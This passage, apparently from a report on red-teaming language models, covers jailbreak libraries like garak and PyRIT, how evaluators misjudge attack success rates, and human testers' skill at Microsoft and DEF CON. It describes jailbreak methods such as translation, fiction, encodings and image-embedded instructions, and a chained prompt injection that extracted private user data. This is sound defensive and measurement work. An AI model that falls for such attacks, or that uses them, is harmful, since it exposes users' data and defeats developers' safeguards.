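### Stored inputs and inputs written during the test

A static test sends inputs fixed in advance, while an adaptive test changes them in response to the target. In many adaptive tests, a second language model plays the attacker. It reads the target's last answer and writes the next message, and the exchange continues until the evaluator reports a success or the attempts run out.

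Derczynski and colleagues built a simple version. They took conversations in which people had provoked toxic answers from a model, and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write messages like those that came just before the toxic answers. They then had it hold short conversations with seven other models, while a classifier scored the answers. The share of toxic answers ranged from 1% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an openly available model from Meta. GPT-4's share was 2.9%. The team couldn't get full results for models from another company, Cohere, because its service rejected many of the attacking messages as too toxic.

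The experiment shows that even a weak attacker could find some failures in the models of the time. It doesn't show that adapting helped, because Derczynski and colleagues didn't compare it with sending the same models an equal number of fixed inputs. Their attacker had no memory of anything before the target's latest answer, and they called this part of the design "almost sub-MVP", roughly, not yet good enough for a first release. Later attackers are much more capable. Promptfoo's Hydra strategy, for example, changes its approach over many turns in response to the target's answers.

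A machine-written input isn't necessarily adaptive. A model can write a thousand new inputs for one company's chatbot before the test begins, but the test is static if nobody changes them afterwards. A test is also static if it uses converters that reword stored inputs without regard to the target's answers. An adaptive attack can also be turned into a static one. garak includes three methods that search for a jailbreak suited to a particular model, which takes time and computing power. Its "cached" versions of these methods replay the results of earlier searches, which is quicker but less effective without the search that made the methods strong.

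A fixed set of manipulations gives every version of a product the same test, so an engineer can compare the results. An adaptive attacker may take a different route each time, so a lower success rate could mean that the product is safer or that the attacker was unlucky. Testers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by saving the adaptive attacker's successful conversations and adding them to the fixed set.

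### Where the entries come from

Most entries in a public library come from other sources. garak's launch list had 21 groups of probes, and Derczynski and colleagues credit only three of them to their own paper. The rest came from research papers, existing datasets, security researchers' blogs and social media posts. One probe contains 666 jailbreaks that other researchers had gathered from online communities. With five answers per jailbreak, that probe alone would now produce 3,330 answers to judge.

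Much of the skill in manipulating language models developed in online communities before anyone wrote papers about it. Derczynski and colleagues cite interviews with people who attack these models, which found that they learned mainly from Twitter and Discord, a chat service. A trick posted there may vanish, or survive only as a screenshot. Even published methods need work before others can use them, because research code often runs only in the setting its authors built. A library keeps tricks in a form that testers can run against any target.

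Incidents and disclosures supply entries too. One garak probe is based on a flaw that a researcher demonstrated in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could have let a hostile web page send a user's conversation to an outsider. 0DIN's *Probes* page offers packs of jailbreaks that 0DIN has disclosed, which users can add to garak. *PyRIT* (2024) credits community members with adding whole attack methods, one that uses an optimised string and another that explores many lines of conversation at once.

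Earlier exercises are the other large source. For example, the conversations used to train garak's GPT-2 attacker came from Anthropic's work with crowdworkers in 2022. A company's own past findings are probably more valuable to it than any of these sources, because each describes a manipulation that has already worked on its product. Tools like Microsoft's RAMPART exist partly to turn such findings into tests.

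Some harms get into libraries much more easily than others. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming tends to concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused a public controversy. Toxic language meets all three criteria. It is harder to write a probe that detects whether a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to people who write in dialect, because no single answer is obviously wrong. Libraries can also lack tests in some languages. At launch, garak's probes were only in English, although it can now translate them.

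### How entries go stale

Once a manipulation is published, defenders can train a model to refuse it or a filter to block it, which makes its entry in the library less informative. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". They suspected that it had affected their own attacker, because developers had already used the same Anthropic conversations to make models safer. It can also happen without a developer intending it, since text published on the web may end up in a model's training data.

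The score on a library can improve faster than the product does. Suppose a library holds 950 old inputs and 50 that were added last month. The developer has trained against all the old ones and none of them works any more, but half of the new ones do. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful, is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. An attacker who reads the forums where the new inputs appeared and tries only those succeeds half the time.

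Adding new entries slows this down, but the old ones still dilute the average unless the report separates them by age. A team could also keep some inputs private so that no developer can train on them, but then outsiders can't check whether the private set is any good.

Some entries can become more effective against newer models. NVIDIA's page compares garak's encoding probes on an early GPT-3 model and on ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was much more susceptible. Only two of the encodings worked on the older model. This is probably because a model has to decode a message before it can follow it, and the older model usually couldn't. A probe that has never worked is therefore worth keeping, since it may start working as models improve.

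### Checking that old failures have not returned

A stale library is still useful for checking that a repair has lasted. A company may retrain its model, replace it with a cheaper one, rewrite the standing instructions or loosen a filter that was annoying customers. Any of these changes could bring back a failure that was fixed a year ago, and attackers can find the old trick as easily as anyone. Running the library before each release takes little effort and can catch such failures. Microsoft recommends its command-line scanner for use in release pipelines, the automated steps software goes through before it reaches users. Promptfoo supports the same use.

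Derczynski and colleagues say it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user configures the run differently and a failure that matters in one context may not matter in another. These objections mostly don't apply when a company compares a product with its own previous version, as long as the rules and settings stay the same. But the tools themselves change. Agent Security Index listed garak 0.17.1 and PyRIT 1.1.0 as the latest releases on 9 November, and both were out of date within a month. New probes in an update could raise the failure rate of a product that hasn't changed.

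Default settings also change. In December 2024 NVIDIA set garak to collect ten answers for each input, but it now collects five. If an input causes a failure one time in ten, and the tries are independent, ten tries have a 65% chance of showing the failure at least once, and five have a 41% chance. A team that updated garak without adjusting this setting might believe it had fixed a failure when it had only run fewer tries. For a regression test, a team should record the tool's version, the inputs, the number of tries and the evaluator, and change them only on purpose.

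### Catalogues of attack classes

A library of known manipulations has to supply the actual inputs that testers send to a chatbot. The OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS only catalogue kinds of risk or attack, so testers can't run them against a chatbot, although people sometimes speak of doing so. The OWASP Top 10 is a short list of risk categories, such as prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI that Microsoft's team uses, draws on real cases and red-team demonstrations.

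*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS together with ATT&CK, its counterpart for ordinary computer systems. Testers can use ATLAS to describe a hostile document or a jailbreak, and ATT&CK to describe the stolen passwords or copied files involved in the same attack. For the email assistant, this would make the team consider what a real scammer would do with the data, as well as the injection itself.

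Tags link libraries to catalogues. Each garak probe has tags from the OWASP list and several other schemes, including CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. Testers can run only the probes with a given tag, or group the report by tag for a manager who knows the OWASP list but not garak. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings produce different headline results from the same answers, so a team could make a weakness look concentrated or scattered just by changing the grouping.

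Catalogues also help expose gaps in testing. If a category has no probes, the tester knows that the run didn't test it. But a category that appears in the report may have been tested poorly, because one weak probe is enough to include it. Stored prompts also can't test some categories. In 2024, garak did not cover faulty access controls or security problems in the wider system, and Derczynski and colleagues recommended pairing it with other tools for those.

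### A library small enough for a spreadsheet

A library doesn't need special software. Indicator, a publication that runs its own tests of AI products, has a guide for journalists, analysts and researchers, written by someone who built a red team at Google. The guide has six steps: define the harms, build testing personas, create a prompt library, explore, turn the successful attacks into "failure archetypes", and run an optimised attack. Testers create the library before they explore freely, so they can use it as a starting point. The archetypes describe the general pattern behind the successful attacks.

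Such a library could be a spreadsheet with one row per input and columns for the harm, the persona, the product, the date and the answer. Suppose a reporter wants to know whether chatbots will write fake reviews for a restaurant. Four personas, from the owner to an annoyed competitor, with five requests each and three wordings of each request, would make 60 inputs. Sending each input five times to three chatbots would produce 900 answers. One person could read them all in a few days, which is an advantage over a large scan where nobody looks beyond the percentages.

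The small library also has the advantage that no developer has trained a model against the reporter's wording, although developers may have seen many similar requests. But it reflects one person's idea of how people misuse a product. Writing requests for several personas helps, provided the personas differ in what they want and how they ask.

Indicator limits its guide to safety, meaning whether someone can use a product to cause harm, and leaves security testing to people with other skills and tools. It also allows for testing without the developer's knowledge, which goes beyond red-teaming in the strict, authorised sense, and warns that the company may ban the tester from the service. Its firmest rule is that testers should never create anything illegal to prove that they can. They should use synthetic images or pictures of objects to check whether a tool has a dangerous capability.

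## How a tool decides that a manipulation has worked

A tool can test whether a homework helper swears by searching each answer for rude words. This works well because the word itself is the failure. Most tests are harder. To tell whether a chatbot gave real help with a scam or only lectured about scams, software has to interpret several paragraphs, and it often gets this wrong. Its mistakes carry over into the attack success rate, which is usually the first number people read in a scan's results.

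### The evaluator is part of the formula

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the attack success rate, or ASR, in a way that makes the evaluator, E, explicit:

ASR(E) = [E(x₁, M(x₁)) + … + E(x_N, M(x_N))] / N

N is the number of attempts, x₁ is the first input and M(x₁) is the model's answer to it. E equals 1 if the evaluator counts the attempt as a success and 0 if it doesn't.

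The success rate depends on the inputs, the model and the evaluator. If a tester rescores the same stored answers with a different evaluator, the rate can change. So it is a mistake to quote the rate as a property of the model alone, as people often do.

### Keyword rules and model judges

Many keyword rules search for refusals. If an answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot help", the rule counts the attempt as failed, and otherwise as successful. Such rules take very little computation and always give the same verdict on the same answer, but they ignore context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to write unethical content. Another rule missed a success because the answer lacked a colon. Rules that search for forbidden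 text make the opposite mistake of counting refusals as successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run that appeared to contain many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

A model judge is a language model that receives the request, the answer and written instructions for judging whether the attack succeeded. It can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but it may misapply its instructions. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, an answer refused the request and then gave the forbidden advice. The judge noted the advice but still marked the attack as failed, on the grounds that any refusal was enough. Some developers instead train a smaller model, called a classifier, for this one task.

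These methods can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. The table gives the average success rates for three of the eight jailbreaks and for the same requests with no jailbreak.

| Form of the request | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Model judge |
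|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into a less widely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Placed in a fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Reworded to be persuasive | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The keyword rule rated translation the most successful of the eight jailbreaks, but the model judge rated it the least successful and scored it below the unchanged requests. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal, so the keyword rule counted them as successes.

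The keyword rule was clearly wrong about those answers. For the fictional stories, the classifier rejected every answer and the judge accepted more than a third, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which was closer to the truth. The experiment shows that evaluators can disagree this badly, but with 50 requests and three small models, it can't show how often they do.

### How 10 successes become 27%

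Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. The evaluator catches 90% of the successes, which is 9, and wrongly flags 20% of the 90 failures as successes, which is 18. It therefore reports 27 successes, a 27% success rate, but only a third of them are real.

Failed attempts far outnumber successful ones, so even a moderate rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real findings. The problem gets worse as a product gets safer. If engineers fixed half of the weaknesses, so that only 5 attempts succeeded, the reported success rate would fall from 27% to 23.5%, and their manager might reasonably conclude that the repair had hardly worked. If they fixed every weakness, the evaluator would still report a success rate of 20%.

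Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

A tester who knows both of the evaluator's error rates can calculate the true rate. In the example, (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the correct rate of 0.10. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, applies this standard correction to a judge that flags too much. It presents the corrected figures only as a check on its main results, which is sensible because if the evaluator really flagged 25% of failures instead of 20%, the same calculation would give about 3%.

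To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from the product under test. The sample must include answers that the evaluator passed, because an engineer who reads only garak's hit log can find false alarms but not missed successes.

According to *Agentic Security*, the default pattern-matching scorers in most red-teaming tools catch roughly 90% of successful manipulations but also flag roughly 30% of harmless answers. If one attempt in ten succeeds, only a quarter of the answers they flag are real successes.

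### What happened when researchers replaced garak's evaluators

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu published their study of garak in March 2026. They ran version 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, using 25 categories of attack and up to 100 inputs in each. They set the models' randomness to the minimum and ran the tests three times on each model, which produced about 23,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

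Two evaluators judged every answer. The first was garak's own evaluator for that category, usually a rule, since rules made up 82% of garak's built-in evaluators. The second was Grok 4.1, a language model with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Because both judged the same answers, any disagreement came from the evaluators.

The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3%, for probes that start an offensive sentence for the model to finish, to 97%, for probes built on misleading claims. The success rates may have differed by less, because disagreements can cancel out. If two evaluators disagree on 20 answers and each counts 10 of them as successes, their success rates are identical.

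To estimate which evaluator was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 disputed categories. They gave it more detailed instructions and withheld the earlier verdicts. garak's evaluators matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok 89% of the time. Erez and colleagues say their method raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, but the gain comes from replacing garak's evaluators with Grok, and they used GPT-5.2's labels to measure it.

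The average covers large differences between categories. On probes that ask for malware, garak's evaluator matched the reference labels 21% of the time and Grok matched them 95% of the time. On the misleading claims, garak's evaluator matched 2%. Guessing would have matched far more, so the evaluator and the labels were probably based on nearly opposite definitions of success. But garak's evaluator did better than Grok in four categories, including one that tests whether a model will reproduce text from its training data.

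Upgrading every evaluator is unnecessary. Replacing just the few worst raised overall accuracy to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Accuracy was highest, at 89.9%, when 17 had been replaced, and replacing every evaluator added $5.25 per scan. Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote among three model judges, which was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

The study claims that reported scores can vary by up to "±33%", meaning percentage points. For each category, Erez and colleagues took the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew an error bar of that length on both sides of Grok's success rate. The rate would be off by the full 33 points only if every disagreement went the same way, so the figure is a limit on the error rather than an observed shift. That limit may be too low, because in the study's breakdown by category, Grok matched the labels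 on only 59.5% of answers about controversial topics, which implies an error bar of about 40 points.

These results depend on labels from another language model, GPT-5.2. To check them, the study's first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 wrongly counted 10 failures as successes and missed 4 successes. If it is wrong about 7% of the time overall, the true accuracy of garak's evaluators could be as high as 79% and Grok's as low as 82%, so Grok would still be slightly more accurate.

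The labels are less trustworthy for single categories. The 200 answers average eight for each of the 25 categories, and half of the 14 errors occurred in two categories, encoded text and terminal control codes. Only one person labelled the answers, so it is also unclear whether another person would have agreed. The broad finding that many of garak's rules evaluated modern models' answers poorly looks solid, but the ranking within a category may not be. The study also can't show whether garak's evaluators have improved in later versions.

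### An earlier comparison of four scanners

Two of the same researchers had worked on Brokman and colleagues' 2024 comparison of garak, PyRIT, Giskard (a scanner from the company of the same name) and CyberSecEval (Meta's tool for testing AI systems that write code). The team sent about 5,000 prompts to the models Llama 3, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and labelled 1,045 of the responses by hand.

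All four tools that Brokman and colleagues tested made substantial errors. Garak was the worst, with an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks, and PyRIT's model judges were the most reliable. For one group of attacks on Command R, garak's margin of error (26%) was larger than the success rate it reported (23%). The study excluded responses whose outcome was ambiguous, so errors were probably more common in ordinary use. It tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, so its results are too old to guide a choice between today's versions.

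### How good the model judges are

Replacing rules with a model judge helps only if the judge is accurate, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how accurate such judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, was 92% accurate on one set and 95% on the other. HarmBench, a trained classifier, was 88% accurate on the first. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on answers to plain harmful requests and found it 45% accurate on one model's answers and 58% on another's. On average, the four judges in that study did slightly better than chance.

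The gap probably comes mainly from the choice of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, so one judge had already misclassified most of the set. The set also contained hardly any of the plain refusals that every judge gets right. The near-chance result therefore describes performance on difficult answers, and a judge would do much better over a whole scan.

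That is only partly reassuring, because success rates are based on flagged answers, and 78% of those in this sample were false alarms. Some attacks also unintentionally select for a judge's mistakes. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful, so it is very likely to find one that the judge wrongly flags. On one small model, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

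Using several judges doesn't reliably correct the errors of one. For several kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Judges can also disagree. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts, and in *MultiBreak* (2026) two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models tested.

Mu's results suggest that a judge's instructions matter more than the number of judges. Five of the six evaluators ran on the same underlying language model, so most of the differences between them came from their procedures. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. StrongReject, the runner-up, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Both beat the evaluators that asked for a single overall verdict.

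Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. Mu's second set had 330 answers, of which 73 were successful jailbreaks, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Both sets were in English. Each was built by the developers of one of the six evaluators, which might have favoured that evaluator, although JADES also came first on the set built by a rival.

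It is easier to judge whether an attack has worked when success has an observable effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, counts an attack as successful only if it has such an effect, so an agent merely reading a hostile text does not count. People who checked samples of its two judges' verdicts agreed with 94% of one judge's and 98% of the other's, and in every error they found, the judge had recorded a success that hadn't happened. For the email assistant, searching for the test link may make a model judge unnecessary.

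### People disagree too

All of these accuracy figures assume that the human labels are correct. People can follow an argument and recognise a sarcastic refusal, but they are slow. At 30 seconds an answer, labelling the 23,000 answers in the garak study would take one person about 190 hours.

Human labellers also disagree, particularly about answers that comply halfway. Three people labelled each answer in the larger of Mu's two sets as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a test of whether models abandon a position under pressure, reports much weaker agreement. On a similar scale, two people scored 0.395 with each other and between 0.405 and 0.469 with the model judge. The comparison covers only 30 answers, but it suggests that the same borderline cases were hard for both the judge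 and the people.

A clearer definition of success would help more than another labeller. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would never work. StrongReject's scale rates how specific and convincing the answer is. A vague but willing answer could count as a success by the first standard but not the second, without anybody having made a mistake.

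### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately.

Published success rates are sometimes not comparable because the methods had different numbers of attempts. In one comparison, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. But the new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single answer, and extra attempts alone raise the rate of almost any method. The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the share of attempts that worked or the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

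The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two products, each of which fails to resist half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Suppose the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks on the first product and mislabels 16% of failed ones as successes, while for the second product these figures are 90% and 30%. It will report a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, making the second look considerably less safe.

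This also complicates regression testing. Keeping the evaluator fixed between releases removes one source of error, but a retrained model may decline requests in a new style that the evaluator misclassifies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding of a similar problem between models, in which two judges frequently misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

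The choice of prompts can also make a comparison misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a well-known study that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and harmless for two. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence about safety if most of the requests were arguably allowed. Comparing categories is also risky, since a higher rate for hate speech than for fraud may only mean that the hate speech prompts were easier.

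Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each product and each attack method. Nguyen and colleagues would add the definition of success, the number of attempts, the rule for stopping, and the judge's version and instructions. They also want researchers to disclose whether the judge helped to guide the attack, because an attack refined using a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A tester who only wants to prove that a weakness exists needs little of this. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude that kind of red-teaming from their argument because it depends on a confirmed example, not on a success rate.

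## What the tester's skill adds

Even when a tester needs only one confirmed example, they still have to find it, and a library of known manipulations helps only if somebody has met a similar weakness before. Otherwise the result depends on the tester's own abilities, which include choosing what matters, adapting to replies, combining weaknesses across a system, knowing the subject, language and culture, and judging harm. Software is already good at some of these, and people who argue about whether it can replace "human creativity" often mean different abilities.

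### Why Microsoft keeps people involved

A skilled tester knows which attacks to leave out, such as those using encodings that a small model can't read, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Microsoft's team found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A tester who knows this can divide the available days sensibly before testing starts.

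A good tester adapts to the system's replies, including refusals. Suppose a homework helper won't swear while playing a pirate but offers "mild" pirate insults instead. The tester asks what counts as mild and works from there. A stored input can't follow up like this, though an adaptive tool can.

Sometimes the tester has to drop one approach and try another. Microsoft tested a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image, which someone had to think of trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques like this often work as well as mathematically optimised inputs, which take more computing power and usually require full access to the model.

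In another operation, Microsoft's testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompt injections to learn about a system's internal functions, then an indirect injection to make it write a script that used those functions. The script ran and extracted private user data. A scan that scored each input separately might have recorded the first step as a minor leak and stopped there.

Knowledge of the subject matters most when an answer looks fine to people without it. A chatbot's advice on a medicine might be polite and cautious but wrong for a child. In several operations, Microsoft's team asked specialists to assess content that neither its own staff nor a language model could evaluate.

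Microsoft's evidence on language is more mixed. Its team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although the developers had done the later stages of training only in English. But all four languages are widely used, and translating a test doesn't show what would give offence in another country. Singapore organised a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024 partly for this reason. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes existing efforts as mostly focused on the West. IMDA, the Singapore agency behind the event, credits annotators as well as red-teamers in its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), since someone who knows the region also has to assess the answers.

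Microsoft's main example of judging harm involves a chatbot talking to someone in distress, such as a user who has lost a loved one. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that include examples of acceptable and risky behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that only human operators can assess the full range of interactions that users might have.

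That conclusion rests on their experience. They report no trial in which people and software judged the same answers, and models have since become much more knowledgeable about specialised subjects. The better reason for keeping people is that somebody at the company has to decide what its product may say to a grieving user, and take responsibility for that decision. A capable model could then apply the decision to thousands of answers.

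### How practitioners describe the craft

In the weeks after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They approached the people most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. Derczynski later helped build garak.

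The version published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025 identifies five characteristics of the work. The participants were looking for the models' limits, meant no harm, worked by hand and built on one another's discoveries. They also had what the study calls an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try combinations without knowing why they work. One participant said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Their methods were still regular enough for the study to list 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

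Much of this skill was not written down. According to *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, most participants had no structured way of recording their prompts or the models' answers, though many thought they should. One described notes and documents in "a jumbled mess". Hobbyists can work this way, but engineers need proper records to reproduce findings. Tools are far better than most people at recording every attempt.

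The study can't show that red-teaming has to be manual, because the researchers chose to study people who write prompts by hand. The finding that participants acted without malice relies on their own accounts. The sample was also mostly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

Inie and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yu and others with 92 participants. People without specialist knowledge managed to jailbreak the models of the time, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, which suggests that skill helped.

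### What firms do with their testers

A skilled tester is of limited use to a firm that doesn't want to hear the results. *Organization Matters*, the interview study from China, found that firms usually brought in red-teamers after the software was built, and occasionally just before release, when a serious finding was least welcome. One tester said his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win. Another tester's team found a way to interrupt the sensors used by a weather-prediction system, and angry managers ordered the team to stop.

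Some firms also defined the work so narrowly that skill hardly mattered. On one social media platform, four people each watched for a different set of banned keywords. An expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. Software could do much of this work. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm didn't want to be the least compliant on safety but would "aim to be the second least".

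Working closely with developers also had a drawback. One participant thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults in the same places and became less creative. Another said a manager had told his team to avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That is poor advice because old failures can return.

Experts didn't always supply the missing knowledge. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, whose questionnaires were sound, but the psychologists didn't know how people would react to the product. Users grew impatient or confused when the chatbot sent the questionnaires, and the company had to shorten them.

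Eleven of the 15 red-teamers who participated had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. An exception was a tester who used ChatGPT to write many versions of misinformation examples, a method his whole team then adopted. He used ChatGPT to produce material for an attack that people had already designed.

Firms can also lose skilled testers by wearing them out. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who looked at disturbing material. One woman described how managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they thought women were less likely to quit. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need to be able to step away from such work and get mental health support.

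These accounts come from 17 people, recruited partly through one another, and more than half had under a year's experience, so they can't show how common any of this is. They suggest that a red team's results depend on its employer as well as its testers' skill. On one project, for example, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

### DEF CON 2023: thousands of testers with fifty minutes each

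The public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 had 2,244 participants, far more than any company's red team. Participants tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person, averaging nine messages each.

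Such a crowd is useful because its members can draw on what they know from their own lives. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in his home state of Oklahoma might use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, after the state passed a law on the subject. A tester in California might never have thought of this. But fifty minutes gives testers little time to learn how a model tends to respond or to rework an idea that fails at first.

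Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, or about one for every six conversations. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. Judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to produce faulty maths. Participants chose which attempts to submit, so this isn't the rate at which the models got sums wrong.

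The White House had helped to design the challenge. While the organisers were still analysing the results, Mislove (2023) wrote on the White House's behalf, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event had shown how outside testers could find new risks. He also argued that models need continuous testing by people with different backgrounds and expertise. Moreno's idea supports his argument about backgrounds, but faulty maths was hardly a new risk.

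### DEF CON 2024: reports that had to convince a judge

The organisers changed the task the next year. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' point of view. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with its filter, WildGuard. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

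A single bad answer no longer earned a full prize. Participants had to show that the system departed from its model card, a published description that CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* compares to a nutrition label. According to CSET (2024), whose staff attended both events, they also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

People judged every report by hand, asking whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. McGregor and colleagues call each decision a "mini-peer review". To keep up, the judges made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick checks, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure.

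One security engineer began by submitting such examples, and the judges rejected them. He and others were frustrated, so the judges added $50 prizes for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Many jailbreaks then came in, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer had known how to break the model from the start, but over two days and several conversations with the judges, he learned to prove that it mattered by demonstrating a general weakness in the filter. He left with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work.

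A policy researcher found a problem with OLMo without using any trick. According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which could be read to include legal advice. The researcher asked for legal advice and received answers that were partly wrong and partly invented, so the organisers changed the card to rule out that use. The researcher's skill was in reading the card and knowing what harm bad legal advice can do. A library of jailbreaks would probably have missed this problem, because the model had no rule against answering.

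The judges needed skill too. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's purpose or on the country, since one culture may celebrate a religious image that another forbids. The judges consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Automated scoring "proved more confusing than useful", according to McGregor and colleagues. They suspect they were able to handle every report only because the participants had such similar backgrounds, and that a wider public would send in problems that needed more kinds of expertise.

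While processing the reports, the judges also found a fault in their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. The participants had no access to this detail when they attacked the system.

The event had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these flaws software would have found.

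### The argument for replacing testers

The case for replacing human testers is based on the premises that finding a failure is mostly a matter of trying enough variations and that software can try more of them than a person can. It also requires that software can choose the attacks, set them up and recognise when one has worked. If all this is true, a company needs people only to start the run and read the report.

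The best evidence about trying variations comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming tools, and they analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on its challenge platform, Crucible. In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret that a model is meant to withhold. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on, so persistence helped.

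In one study, people who used automation solved 69.5% of their challenges, and people who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%. The study counts each person's work on each challenge as one case. People used automation in 347 cases, about 5% of the total, and also worked by hand in 187 of those. The success rate was 76.9% for the purely automated cases and 63.1% for the mixed ones. A person still had to decide what to automate, so the study compares people who had automation with people who didn't.

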